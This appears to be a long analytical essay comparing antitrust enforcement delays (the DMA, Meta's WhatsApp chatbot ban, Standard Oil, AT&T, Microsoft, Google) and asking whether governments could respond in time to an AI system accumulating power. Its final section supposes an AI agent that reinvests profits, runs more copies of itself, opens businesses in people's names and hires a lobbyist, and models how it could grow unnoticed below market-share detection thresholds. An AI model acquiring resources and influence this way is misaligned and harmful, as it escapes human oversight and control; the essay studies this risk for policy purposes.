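The first fines came in April 2025. Apple had to pay €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about other offers. Meta had to pay €200 million for making users choose between a paid subscription and letting it combine their data for personalized ads. Google's turn came in July 2026, with a fine of €460 million over search rankings and another of €430 million over its app store. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) gives the main dates in the Google cases, which show how long one duty took to enforce:

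| Step toward equal treatment in Google's search results | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the DMA | December 2020 | 0 |
| The EU adopts it | September 2022 | 21 |
| The Commission designates Google Search | September 2023 | 33 |
| The duties begin and the Commission opens an investigation | March 2024 | 39 |
| The Commission tells Google it appears to be in breach | March 2025 | 51 |
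| The Commission fines Google and orders changes | July 2026 | 67 |
| Google's deadline to comply | September 2026 | 69 |

### Early evidence of effects

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded in April that the DMA was working and did not need amending. According to the review, smaller browsers have reported a surge in use since phones began asking people to choose a browser. More than 40 companies have adopted tools for transferring people's data from the large platforms, and new app stores have opened. When gatekeepers ask permission to combine personal data, a significant share of users refuse.

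Most of this evidence shows that people and companies are using their new rights, but not whether the gatekeepers have lost any market power. A browser can double its share from 1 to 2 percent of users with little effect on the market leader. The review covers only two years, and the Commission is judging a law that it proposed and enforces. The Commission also admits that small companies often do not know what the DMA entitles them to.

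The law also has drawbacks for users. To comply, Google stopped linking the maps in its European search results to Google Maps, so getting directions takes extra steps. Apple has withheld some features from European customers, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and blames the DMA's requirement to make its products work with competitors'. Apple opposes the law and has a reason to make it look harmful, but some of the engineering and security work it describes is real.

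The DMA has no general defense for conduct that benefits customers. This saves time, but it also lets the Commission ban conduct that would have survived an ordinary antitrust case. The Chicago school's worry about false alarms therefore applies here too, but only to a few very large companies.

Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the law to cover more of AI and cloud computing. But the Commission chose to focus on enforcing the existing duties (Kirkwood, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, 2026). The European Parliament was meanwhile pressing for tougher enforcement, according to Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026).

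### Germany, Britain and Japan

Germany acted before the EU did. Since January 2021, section 19a of its competition act has let the Federal Cartel Office designate companies as having "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then prohibit them from particular practices. Each designation lasts five years, and the office has designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The office needs a separate decision for each practice, because designation alone creates no duties. But appeals go directly to Germany's highest civil court, which removes one stage of delay.

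Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA then writes requirements for that company alone. It designated Google's search business in October 2025, and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms later that month. The search designation included Google's AI-generated answers but initially left out its Gemini assistant. An expert panel had recommended a system like this in March 2019, more than six years before these designations.

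Japan passed a narrower law in June 2024, covering smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It applies to Apple and Google and took full effect in December 2025. Both must allow competing app stores, but they can restrict those stores when necessary for security, privacy or the protection of children. These exceptions protect users more than a flat ban on restrictions would, but they also leave the companies more room to dispute what the law requires.

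### Where the delay goes

By the measures used for the earlier cases, the DMA did not make Europe's first response to Google faster. The Commission opened its formal investigation of Google in November 2010, and the EU adopted the law in September 2022, so the action lag was almost 12 years. The remedy lag was 18 months if measured to the date the duties began, or nearly four years if measured to the July 2026 order on search rankings.

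The DMA did speed up the case itself. The Commission took 28 months from opening the investigation to reaching a decision, about a third of the time it had needed for Google Shopping, which involved similar conduct. It no longer had to prove that Google was dominant or that the rankings harmed competition. The two sides still had to argue about what equal treatment means on a results page, and the decision applying the DMA's two-sentence ban on favoring a gatekeeper's own services to Google Search runs to 153 pages. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that nine services, including a solitaire game, were Google's own and that Google was favoring them.

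Gatekeepers can also go to court. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta in a dispute under the DMA, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

The legislature's delay happens only once. If another company becomes a gatekeeper, its duties should begin about ten months after it passes the thresholds. But the durability test adds another wait. A service that first reached 45 million users in 2024 would not pass the test until the end of 2026. The Commission can act earlier through a market investigation, but this takes longer than an automatic designation and gives the company more to dispute.

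Rules set in advance also work best against practices that the drafters knew about. The DMA covers WhatsApp and requires Meta to let other messaging apps exchange messages with it, but does not address whether AI chatbots may operate on WhatsApp. When Meta excluded chatbots in October 2025, officials turned to ordinary competition law and a faster procedure within it.

### Orders that apply before a decision

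An interim order stops or reverses a company's conduct while officials are still deciding whether it is illegal. To issue one under EU law, the European Commission must show that the conduct appears at first sight to break competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

In March 2025 Meta preinstalled its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, and the Italian competition authority began investigating in July. On October 15, Meta introduced terms that barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the system businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The terms were due to take full effect on January 15, 2026. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), the authority widened its investigation on November 25. On December 24, 70 days after Meta introduced the terms, it ordered the company to suspend them.

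Meta called the Italian watchdog's decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and told Meta in February that an interim order might be necessary. On March 4, Meta let competing chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission decided was high enough to amount to another ban. Meta also offered a free month in May (Hancock 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On June 9, almost eight months after the new terms appeared, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

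The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed in August.

The EU has rarely used this power. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the only earlier order under the current rules was against the chipmaker Broadcom. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) dates that order to 2019. Under the previous rules, the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license a database in 2001, but a court suspended the order within months, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The Microsoft injunction of 1997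 ended similarly, so an early order can save much time only if it survives an appeal.

The case for acting before all the evidence is in depends on which mistake is easier to repair. Suppose officials think there is a 60 percent chance that a company's terms are illegal. If they wait and the terms are illegal, the lost competition costs customers €500 million. If they act and the terms are legal, the company gives away €100 million of service. The expected cost is €300 million for waiting and €40 million for acting.

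Meta in effect disputed the first figure when it argued that chatbots do not need WhatsApp. They do have their own apps and websites, but the Commission rejected this argument and the one about technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission has the better case for small start-ups, which would struggle to reach so many people any other way, but its case is weaker for OpenAI, which already had most of the chatbot market and also gets free access.

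### Partnerships, chips and cloud services

Competition authorities have also looked at the AI industry directly, mostly at its links with older technology companies.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. The investors received shares in revenue or ownership, and some rights to be consulted or to exclusive terms. The AI developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

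If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, most of the money comes back as sales. The developer also builds its systems around those servers, which makes leaving harder. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to change cloud providers, limit other developers' access to computing power, and give the investors sensitive information about the AI companies. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The deals also helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which needed enormous amounts of computing power and had few other ways to pay for it.

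Britain's CMA asked whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger. It began collecting comments in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not review the deal. British law recognizes several levels of control, and moving up a level counts as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, too long ago to review, and had not since gained effective control of its policies. The CMA stressed that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control.

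The decision illustrates a gap in merger control that has little to do with a deal's price. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion in 2019 to about $13 billion, and the two companies came to depend heavily on each other. But the CMA could not identify a later point at which Microsoft had reached the next legal threshold for control. Microsoft may have had no more control than before, since OpenAI was by then buying computing power from Microsoft's competitors.

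Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has faced inquiries on three continents. French officials raided its local offices in September 2023, and the French authority later warned that developers had become dependent on Nvidia's software, which works only with its own chips. News outlets reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department was also investigating. In September 2025 China's regulator said that Nvidia appeared to have violated the conditions of a 2020 merger approval. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is hard to tell whether politics influenced it.

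The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides computing work among chips. The deal was too small to require a filing, but Italy used a national power to demand one and referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission decided that customers had enough alternatives and approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024.

In 2026 the European Commission turned to the computing power that AI companies rent. It expects to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers even though neither meets the thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). They are the two largest cloud services in the EU, but most of their customers are businesses, and the thresholds suit consumer apps better.

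The Commission is also working out how existing duties apply to AI. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must open its Android operating system to other companies' AI services and share search data with competitors. The proposed measures cover data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, according to The Paypers' *European Commission proposes measures requiring Google to share search data under DMA*. Google's AI-generated search answers were still under discussion when the Commission fined the company in July.

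These European measures mostly treat AI developers such as OpenAI as companies that need protection from older platforms. That makes sense while WhatsApp and Android control access to so many people. But none of the 23 services the Commission had designated by April 2026 was a chatbot, even though the DMA's list of service categories includes virtual assistants. The Commission says it will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

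### Is AI a natural monopoly?

How closely officials should watch AI developers depends partly on whether the market tends toward monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could, however they divided the output. Local telephone lines were the usual example.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs little. A popular model also brings in more user data, which helps improve the model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before a monopoly forms, because an established monopolist would be better able to resist regulation.

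Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in the last few years. The lowest price for using OpenAI's leading model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) during 2025. Two start-ups also caught up with Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017.

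Their main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly as developers add computing power, so a much cheaper model can be almost as good as the best one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a model that outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of its earlier research, but other companies could build on what it published.

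They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on having many customers. Finally, they argue that a few months of high profits give companies a reason to keep inventing, so the government should leave the market for models alone for now.

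Some of this shows only that a monopoly is avoidable. By their rough figures, training a model costs $1 billion and serving its users costs $5 billion. One company could do both for $6 billion, while two companies sharing the same users would spend $7 billion in total because each would have to train a model. The market therefore fits the formal definition of a natural monopoly, since one company can serve it more cheaply than two. But 17 percent is a small amount to pay for competition, and with revenue of $13 billion both companies could make money. If training cost $20 billion and nothing else changed, one company would spend $25 billion and two would spend $45 billion. The conclusion that a monopoly is avoidable therefore depends on training costs growing no faster than the market.

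Fast followers also help some customers more than others. A six-month-old model may be fine for summarizing documents, but a company that uses AI to find security flaws before attackers do may need the best model available.

The strongest reply is that competition among AI models would not prevent a company from gaining power through something all the models need. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud services and companies that operate at several levels of the industry, and they agree that chips and cloud services look more concentrated than models. Standard Oil's refineries were cheap to copy too, and on one influential account its power came from transport.

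Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, describes how this could happen with access to the models themselves. Many apps run on a model that they rent from a developer whose own app competes with them. The developer can give those apps slower service or fewer features without ever raising its price. In Besanson's model, it gives its own app better service when

*α m s*ᵤ [(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] > *R*

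Here *α* is how much an app's quality depends on the rented model, *m* is the developer's profit margin on its own app, *s*ᵤ is that app's market share and *s* is each competitor's. *R* is the rental income the developer would lose, at the margin, because worse service drives competitors away. If *α* is 0.6, *m* is 1.67, the developer's app has 40 percent of users and each competitor has 10 percent, the left side is 0.28. The developer then favors its own app if *R* is 0.21, but not if competitors can leave more easily and *R* rises above 0.28.

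The model makes this behavior look somewhat worse than it is. Of the 0.28, 0.24 comes from the developer's gain from improving its own app, which customers would want, and only 0.04 comes from holding competitors back. Besanson also assumes a single developer, while businesses in 2026 could choose among at least three large ones and use software that switches between them. The paper presents its ratings of actual companies as comparisons under stated assumptions, not as measurements.

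It also considers developers that reserve their most capable model for selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group. Developers may have good safety reasons for doing this, but an app maker outside the group cannot get the same capability by paying more, and cheaper models from competitors do not help until they catch up.

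Both sides' arguments depend heavily on how easily customers can switch. If businesses can replace one model with another in a few days, a developer that mistreats them will lose them. But businesses that have built their products around one company's model and run it on that company's cloud may have only one practical choice, even in a market with four good models.

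## The delays compared, and what explains them

Several governments turned to rules set in advance because ordinary antitrust cases seemed too slow. Six American cases show where the delays occurred. The lags below are in years, and dominance begins when a company first holds more than half of its market.

| Company | Dominant from | First official inquiry | Decisive suit | Final judgment | Remedy in force | Recognition lag | Action lag | Remedy lag |
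|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1870s, exact year unknown | 1879 | 1906 | 1911 | 1911 | 0 to 9 | 27 | 5 |
| AT&T (breakup) | 1879 or 1894, disputed | 1906 | 1974 | 1982 | 1984 | 27 or 12 | 68 | 9 |
| IBM (computers) | 1955 or earlier | 1952 or 1969, disputed | 1969, dropped | None | None | 0 to 14 | No US remedy | No US remedy |
| Microsoft | About 1985 | 1990 | 1998 | 2002 | 2002 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
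| Google search | About 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2025, on appeal | 2026, most terms | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | Disputed | 2012, review of a purchase | 2020, lost | 2025, on appeal | None | Unknown | No remedy | No remedy |

The first inquiry into IBM has two possible dates because the Justice Department sued the company twice. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) describes a 1952 suit over punched-card machines, which IBM settled in 1956. Officials were therefore already watching IBM when it came to dominate computers, but they did not sue over computers until 1969. The FTC's 2012 review of Meta concerned only the purchase of Instagram, and the FTC and Meta never agreed on whether Meta had a monopoly.

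### Quick to notice, slow to act

In all four cases that produced a remedy, officials took longer to act than to notice. The recognition lag was at most about 30 percent of the time from dominance to remedy. The remedy lags were fairly similar, from four and a half to nine years, while the action lags ranged from eight to 68 years.

The half-the-market rule dates dominance early, so a stricter rule would shorten the recognition lags and strengthen this pattern. AT&T weakens the pattern if the Kingsbury commitment of 1913 counts as the remedy, because the government then took 12 or 27 years to notice and only seven to act. The 68-year figure depends on treating the breakup as the remedy that mattered.

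Counting the opening of an inquiry as recognition is also a lenient standard. The Hepburn committee was investigating railroads, and it could not order Standard Oil to do anything.

Officials often noticed a problem because someone complained, as Netscape did to the Justice Department and Foundem did to the European Commission. The European Court of Auditors, which reviews the work of EU institutions, reported in 2020 that 23 of the 25 cartels the Commission investigated from 2010 to 2017 came to light because a member confessed, hoping to avoid or reduce a fine. The comparison is loose, because cartels are secret and dominance usually isn't. But the auditors also found that the Commission had few people to monitor markets on its own initiative and had carried out only four inquiries into whole sectors since 2005. A company that grows without provoking an organized rival to complain may go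 unnoticed for longer than any of the six in the table.

### How long less famous cases take

Marx (1975), in *Economic Theory and Judicial Process*, mentions that proceedings to break up a monopolist lasted eight years on average. In *Failed Expectations* (1989), William Kovacic, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, writes that monopolization suits often lasted eight to ten years. The remedy lag averaged about six years in the four cases with a remedy, so these famous suits were not unusually slow once the government had filed them.

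The European Commission is somewhat faster. The auditors found that it took about four years on average to reach a formal antitrust decision after registering a case, though several cases took up to eight. Complex cases about dominance in transport, energy and digital markets took especially long. Appeals added more time.

Merger reviews move much faster because the law sets a deadline. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, and it met the legal limits in every case the auditors sampled. Its antitrust investigations have no such limit. Most mergers are also easier to judge, since the Commission had no concerns about 94 percent of them. But the deadlines also left the Commission relying heavily on what the merging companies told it and struggling to check complicated answers, which helps explain how Facebook could mislead it about WhatsApp.

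Monopolization suits are also rare. Kovacic counted 145 federal suits from 1890 to 1989, 136 against single companies and nine against groups that had gained or kept monopoly power together. The government won a substantial breakup in 34 of them, or 23 percent. Kovacic took most of the count from Richard Posner's work, beginning with *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970).

Most of the suits came in three bursts: 1904 to 1920, 1937 to 1956, and 1969 to 1982. Each burst followed years in which officials had welcomed mergers or left dominant companies alone. A company that became dominant just after a burst ended could expect a long wait before it was sued, whatever it had done.

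Broader counts of monopolization cases are a poor guide to companies that grow step by step. *Criminal Enforcement of Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (2022) finds that only 20 of the 175 criminal monopolization cases the Justice Department brought between 1903 and 1977 concerned a company excluding competitors on its own.

### Missing law, disputed markets and long trials

The lack of an antitrust law explains the first part of the delay over Standard Oil, but the delay continued after the Sherman Act passed. In the sugar case of 1895, the Supreme Court left alone a company with 98 percent of the country's refining capacity. Two years later it struck down a price-fixing agreement. According to Kovacic, businesses concluded that the courts would punish competitors for agreeing on prices but not for merging. About 3,000 companies disappeared in mergers from 1897 to 1904.

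Some officials were content with this. Attorney General Richard Olney, whose department had lost the sugar case, wrote that he had chosen not to prosecute "under a law I believe to be no good." The Court changed direction in 1904, when it stopped two railroads from combining, and the government sued Standard two years later.

A disputed market definition can decide a case, as it did for du Pont and Meta. It may also discourage officials from suing, though nobody can count the suits they never brought. Free services make the problem worse. The European auditors note that officials traditionally look at prices, market shares and profit margins. These measures work badly when a company charges one group nothing and uses its hold on that group to impose unfair terms on another.

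Marx blames the length of cases on the need to prove wrongful conduct as well as monopoly power, a task that often produced 100,000 pages of documents. Some scholars have proposed a no-fault rule, under which the government could act against large and lasting monopoly power without proving bad conduct. That would shorten trials, but it would also let the government act against companies that had won their customers fairly.

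Gathering and answering evidence takes time even when both sides cooperate. By late 1978, the two sides in the IBM case had produced about 91 million pages of documents and taken more than 1,300 depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The trial ran to about 700 days. The FTC's case against Exxon and seven other oil companies never reached trial. After eight years, both sides agreed that collecting the evidence would take at least several more, and the agency dropped the case in 1981.

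Some of this delay is tactical. The European auditors found that some companies repeatedly asked for more time, answered questions four to eight months late and sometimes a year and a half, or offered settlements that would not have solved the problem. Other delays were the Commission's own fault. Judges can limit delay, as Judge Jackson did in the Microsoft case by restricting the number of witnesses.

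Agencies also have limited staff. Equitable Growth (2019), a research group in Washington, reports that merger filings in the United States rose by nearly 80 percent from 2010 to 2018, while enforcement actions against mergers stayed at around 40 a year. In 1989, according to Kovacic, a new lawyer at the federal antitrust agencies earned $30,000 to $45,000 less than one at a private firm. Many agency lawyers stayed only long enough to gain experience, so those who had built an eight-year case could easily leave before it ended.

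### Politics and the fear of punishing success

The clearest evidence of lobbying comes from the AT&T case, in which the president of Bell Laboratories drafted a letter for the Defense Department. Capture is harder to prove, because officials who side with a company may find its arguments convincing.

Benefits to customers give officials a defensible reason to hold back, as the FTC did over the search bias complaints in 2013. Scherer notes that the lower court in the Standard Oil case, by contrast, refused to give any weight to lower prices or more efficient operation. Modern courts do consider such benefits, which is fairer to the company but gives both sides more to argue about.

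Changes of government can interrupt a case or weaken it. The IBM suit lasted through five presidents, nine attorneys general and seven heads of the antitrust division. Warren Harding's election in 1920 began eight years of narrow enforcement, and the Bush administration settled with Microsoft on milder terms than its predecessor had sought. But a new administration doesn't always change course. The search case against Google has continued through two changes of president.

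Kovacic identifies a less obvious political problem. An official who files a major suit gets the credit immediately, while the benefits of training staff and studying industries usually come after that official has left. This encourages agencies to start cases they have not prepared well enough to win.

Judges have also been cautious about breaking up companies that lost antitrust cases. In 1916 a federal judge found that American Can had broken the law but refused to dissolve it, writing that he was "frankly reluctant to destroy so finely adjusted an industrial machine." The government sued the aluminum maker Alcoa in 1937 and won on appeal in 1945, but in 1950 another judge refused to order a breakup.

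Trials and appeals account for most of the remedy lag, which has changed surprisingly little in a century. They can't explain most of the action lag, which ends when the government files the suit that leads to a remedy. Officials at first had no suitable law to use against Standard Oil. Once such a law existed, the delay came mainly from governments that could have sued but did not, or that settled for less, as the Justice Department did with AT&T in 1956.

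### The cases that never became famous

Famous cases may mislead readers about how gradual dominance usually ends. Suppose 100 companies each gain more than half of their market. Rivals overtake 60 of them within ten years, and an investigation or a small settlement restrains another 30 within five. The other ten stay dominant for 30 years, until a major lawsuit ends. Historians write about those ten, so their readers conclude that the usual delay is 30 years, although 90 of the 100 problems ended within ten.

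Something like this happens with mergers. Wollmann's study of the 2001 threshold change suggests that the prospect of a review had been stopping hundreds of deals a year, and this deterrence does not appear in any court case.

But the record leaves out powerful companies that nobody investigated. Marx reports that nearly half of all antitrust actions since 1890 had concerned food, building materials and service trades, where concentration was generally low. Three large companies can raise prices by watching and following each other, while twenty small ones have to meet and agree, which is illegal and leaves evidence. Officials may therefore have spent much of their time on the companies that were easiest to catch.

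Unfinished cases also bias the average remedy lag downward. The lag can be measured only in completed cases, so any average leaves out Meta, Amazon and Apple, where a remedy may take a long time or never come.

These biases make it impossible to say how often a company that grows in small steps becomes hard to control. They matter less for the narrower question of what happens after a company has become dominant and stayed dominant, as happened in all six cases.

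### Delay as a safeguard

A court can lift a mistaken ban on a contract, but it cannot easily reassemble a company after dividing its staff, laboratories and customers. The U.S. Department of Justice warned in a 2008 report, which it later withdrew, that a breakup might leave one of the new companies with no research operation, or two of them with weaker ones. One expert the department consulted estimated that the transition from the old AT&T to the new one had cost the economy about $5 billion in output.

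Officials also choose the wrong targets. Kovacic found that most of the suits from 1969 to 1982 either collapsed before trial or failed to prove a violation. The FTC began the Exxon case under political pressure over rising energy prices, and eventually dismissed its complaints against du Pont, General Foods and the cereal maker Kellogg. If the government could have broken up companies within two years of suing them, some of these weak cases might have ended in breakups.

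Haste can also lose a remedy, as it did when Judge Jackson ordered the breakup of Microsoft without a hearing on the disputed evidence.

All this justifies the time courts spend testing evidence, especially before a breakup, but not waiting a year and a half for a company to answer a letter. No court tested the government's case against Google in the seven years between the FTC's decision not to sue in 2013 and the Justice Department's suit. The argument for taking time is also weaker for orders a court can reverse, such as a temporary ban on exclusive contracts. A long trial doesn't guarantee a sound decision either, since the IBM trial ended without one of any kind.

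### Schumpeter's case for patience

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that ordinary price competition matters less than competition from new products and technologies, which can destroy an established company. He called this process "creative destruction." In a passage that Scherer quotes, Schumpeter wrote that such competition "disciplines before it attacks," so a company with no visible rivals may still act as if it had some. If he was right, a slow antitrust system does little harm, because new competition, or the threat of it, already limits companies' market power.

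IBM is the best example in his favor. Its 1956 settlement required it to sell some of its capacity to make punched cards if its share of that business was still above 50 percent in 1962. Its share was still 53 percent, so it had to sell, but computers were already replacing the machines that used the cards. By 1982, according to Crandall, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered when the second suit began in 1969.

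The Disruptive Competition Project's *The Great Antitrust Breakup*, a post on a technology industry blog, makes the same case about Microsoft. By 2015, without being broken up, Microsoft had fallen to third place in new devices, counting phones and tablets as well as computers. It was also making its programs for Apple's and Google's systems, one of the changes the breakup was meant to encourage. The industry has an interest in this argument, but the facts support it reasonably well.

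Scherer looked at seven industries with famous monopolization cases, including oil, electric lamps, telephones and computers. In each, the original product came from someone other than the eventual monopolist, or from a company that was still small. Many of the companies resisted new ideas once they were dominant, and several held back innovations until a newcomer threatened them. Scherer agrees with Schumpeter that the threat from newcomers is the best spur to innovation, and concludes that the law should keep markets open to them.

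This is a good answer, because creative destruction works only if newcomers can reach customers. Standard Oil's control of pipelines, AT&T's refusal to connect its competitors and Microsoft's treatment of Netscape all made it harder for them to do so. The market may also take a very long time to end a company's dominance. The Bell companies dominated American telephone service for most of a century.

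The cost of waiting for a market to correct itself depends on how much harm monopoly does. Crandall cites a 1954 estimate by the economist Arnold Harberger that monopoly cost the United States only 0.1 percent of national output. Later estimates range from 0.02 to 13.1 percent, or up to 4 percent if they leave out the cost of advertising. In a $30 trillion economy, 0.1 percent is $30 billion a year and 4 percent is $1.2 trillion. Waiting ten years may be sensible if the loss is $30 billion a year, but it is very hard to defend if the loss is $1.2 trillion.

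### Whether breakups helped

Crandall collected 423 monopolization cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Of the 336 civil cases, 95 ended in a structural remedy, 69 required the company to license its patents or other intellectual property, and 172 only restricted its conduct. Most of the structural remedies separated companies that had merged or worked together. Crandall found only a handful of cases against a single company that had grown without mergers.

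He then examined the best-known cases and found little sign that the remedies had increased competition or lowered prices. The tobacco and aluminum industries each went from one dominant company to three, with no measurable effect on prices. Movie tickets became more expensive after the courts made the big film companies give up their theaters, though television was greatly changing the business at the same time. Standard Oil was already losing market share when the Supreme Court broke it up.

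AT&T was the exception, because competition in long-distance service grew quickly after the breakup. Crandall argues that an equal access rule would have been enough, and his evidence comes partly from Canada. Canada opened long-distance service to competition in 1992 and required equal access without separating Bell Canada's local and long-distance businesses. By 1999 new companies carried 35 percent of the traffic. In the United States, new companies did not reach that share until 1990, 16 years after MCI entered the market. Britain required neither separation nor equal access, and British Telecom still had about 73 percent of the market in 1998.

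The comparison supports equal access, but it is not a clean test of the breakup because two of the largest new companies in Canada were AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, whose American namesakes had already competed with each other for years.

Crandall, who was a consultant to Microsoft when he wrote the survey, accepts that the evidence on the oldest cases is often too limited for firm conclusions. Nobody can observe what prices would have been without a breakup, so a lack of visible improvement is weak evidence of failure. Prices also don't measure innovation, which patent studies suggest rose after the breakups of both Standard Oil and AT&T. Some scholars have reached more favorable conclusions. Kovacic cites a 1978 book by D. Waldman, which found that suits threatening a breakup had led dominant companies to change their behavior in ways that made it easier for competitors to enter.

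Crandall attributes several of the failures to the government acting after the market had already changed. He therefore expects little from such suits, but the delay could equally be a reason to bring them sooner.

Scherer prefers to speed up antitrust cases. He concludes from the seven he reviewed that courts can handle complicated questions about technology, but that in most of the cases "it took far too long," and some needed several attempts. By the time the judges were ready to rule, the industries had changed so much that the remedies the government first wanted no longer fit.

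Scherer's verdict also has limits. He chose seven great cases, which are the most likely to have been slow, and he had testified against both IBM and Microsoft. He also does not say how fast a court could have gone without making more mistakes. The quickest results he found came from settlements, and companies settle only when they expect the terms to do them little harm. He thinks AT&T in 1982 and the copier maker Xerox in 1975 misjudged this and gave away more than they intended, but a government can't count on companies making that mistake.

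His own, more modest proposal would let judges hire an expert in the technology to help them weigh the evidence. Judge Jackson tried to do this in the Microsoft case, but Microsoft objected to his choice and blocked the appointment.

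## Whether an AI gathering resources would meet the same delays

The argument that connects antitrust history to AI has three premises:

1. When companies became dominant through steps that each seemed acceptable, governments took many years to do anything effective.
2. Governments would respond no faster to an AI system that gathered money, computing power and influence in the same way.
3. Such a system could pass the point where anyone could reverse its gains before the response arrived.

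If all three are true, a government that waited for clear proof of a problem would get the proof too late to use it.

Suppose a company sets up an AI agent to run an online store and lets it reinvest the profits. The agent rents more servers, runs more copies of itself and opens other businesses in people's names. It buys a few small suppliers and hires a lobbyist. Customers like the prices, and the landlords and suppliers get paid on time. Anyone who looked at only one of these steps would see a successful business.

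The antitrust cases support the claim about past delays, at least for companies that stayed dominant. Of the four American cases that ended in a remedy, the fastest took twelve and a half years from the first inquiry. But famous cases are probably slower than typical ones, and officials can act quickly when they have the right power. Italy suspended Meta's WhatsApp terms 70 days after Meta introduced them. It is harder to say whether governments would treat an AI differently, and whether a delay of several years would matter.

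### What a delay costs at different speeds

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the share grows in the meantime. One way to describe growth in a share *s* is by its odds, *s*/(1 − *s*). A share of 5 percent has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. If the odds double every *d* years, then after *t* years they are

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (1/19) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *t* is 6.25 years, the 75 months from the first press report of Netscape's complaint to the end of the Microsoft case. If the odds double every two years (*d* = 2), they grow almost ninefold in that time and the share reaches 31 percent. If they double every half year (*d* = 0.5), they grow about 5,800-fold and the share passes 99 percent.

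| Time for the odds to double | Share after 6.25 years, starting from 5% | Years to go from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 13% | 17.0 |
| 2 years | 31% | 8.5 |
| 1.2 years | 66% | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 80% | 4.2 |
| 6 months | 99.7% | 2.1 |

Standard Oil's share of refining rose from about 10 percent in 1870 to 80 percent in 1880, so its odds doubled roughly every two years. Internet Explorer's share of browser use rose from 20 to 90 percent in 75 months, so its odds doubled every 1.2 years. The two fastest rates in the table are faster than both of these, and nobody has measured such a rate for an AI system.

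The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because the formula assumes that nothing slows the growth before the government acts. In practice, competitors usually copy what works, and suppliers raise their prices when one buyer wants everything they have.

It also starts at 5 percent, which would be an enormous share of the world's computing power, for example. A system that started with one part in 100,000 would need more than 12 doublings to reach 5 percent, and fewer than four more to reach half. It would spend more than three quarters of its rise below 5 percent, too small to be detected by a test based on market share. Officials who watched for unusual growth instead of size would have much longer to react, but they would also investigate many ordinary start-ups.

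### Growing fast and pulling ahead

An AI system can grow very fast without gaining on anyone. If its resources double every *a* years and everyone else's double every *b* years, the odds double every *d* years, where

1/*d* = 1/*a* − 1/*b*

Suppose the system's resources double every six months and everyone else's double every 7.2 months. Then *d* is three years. After 6.25 years the system has almost 6,000 times the resources it started with, but its share has risen only from 5 to 18 percent.

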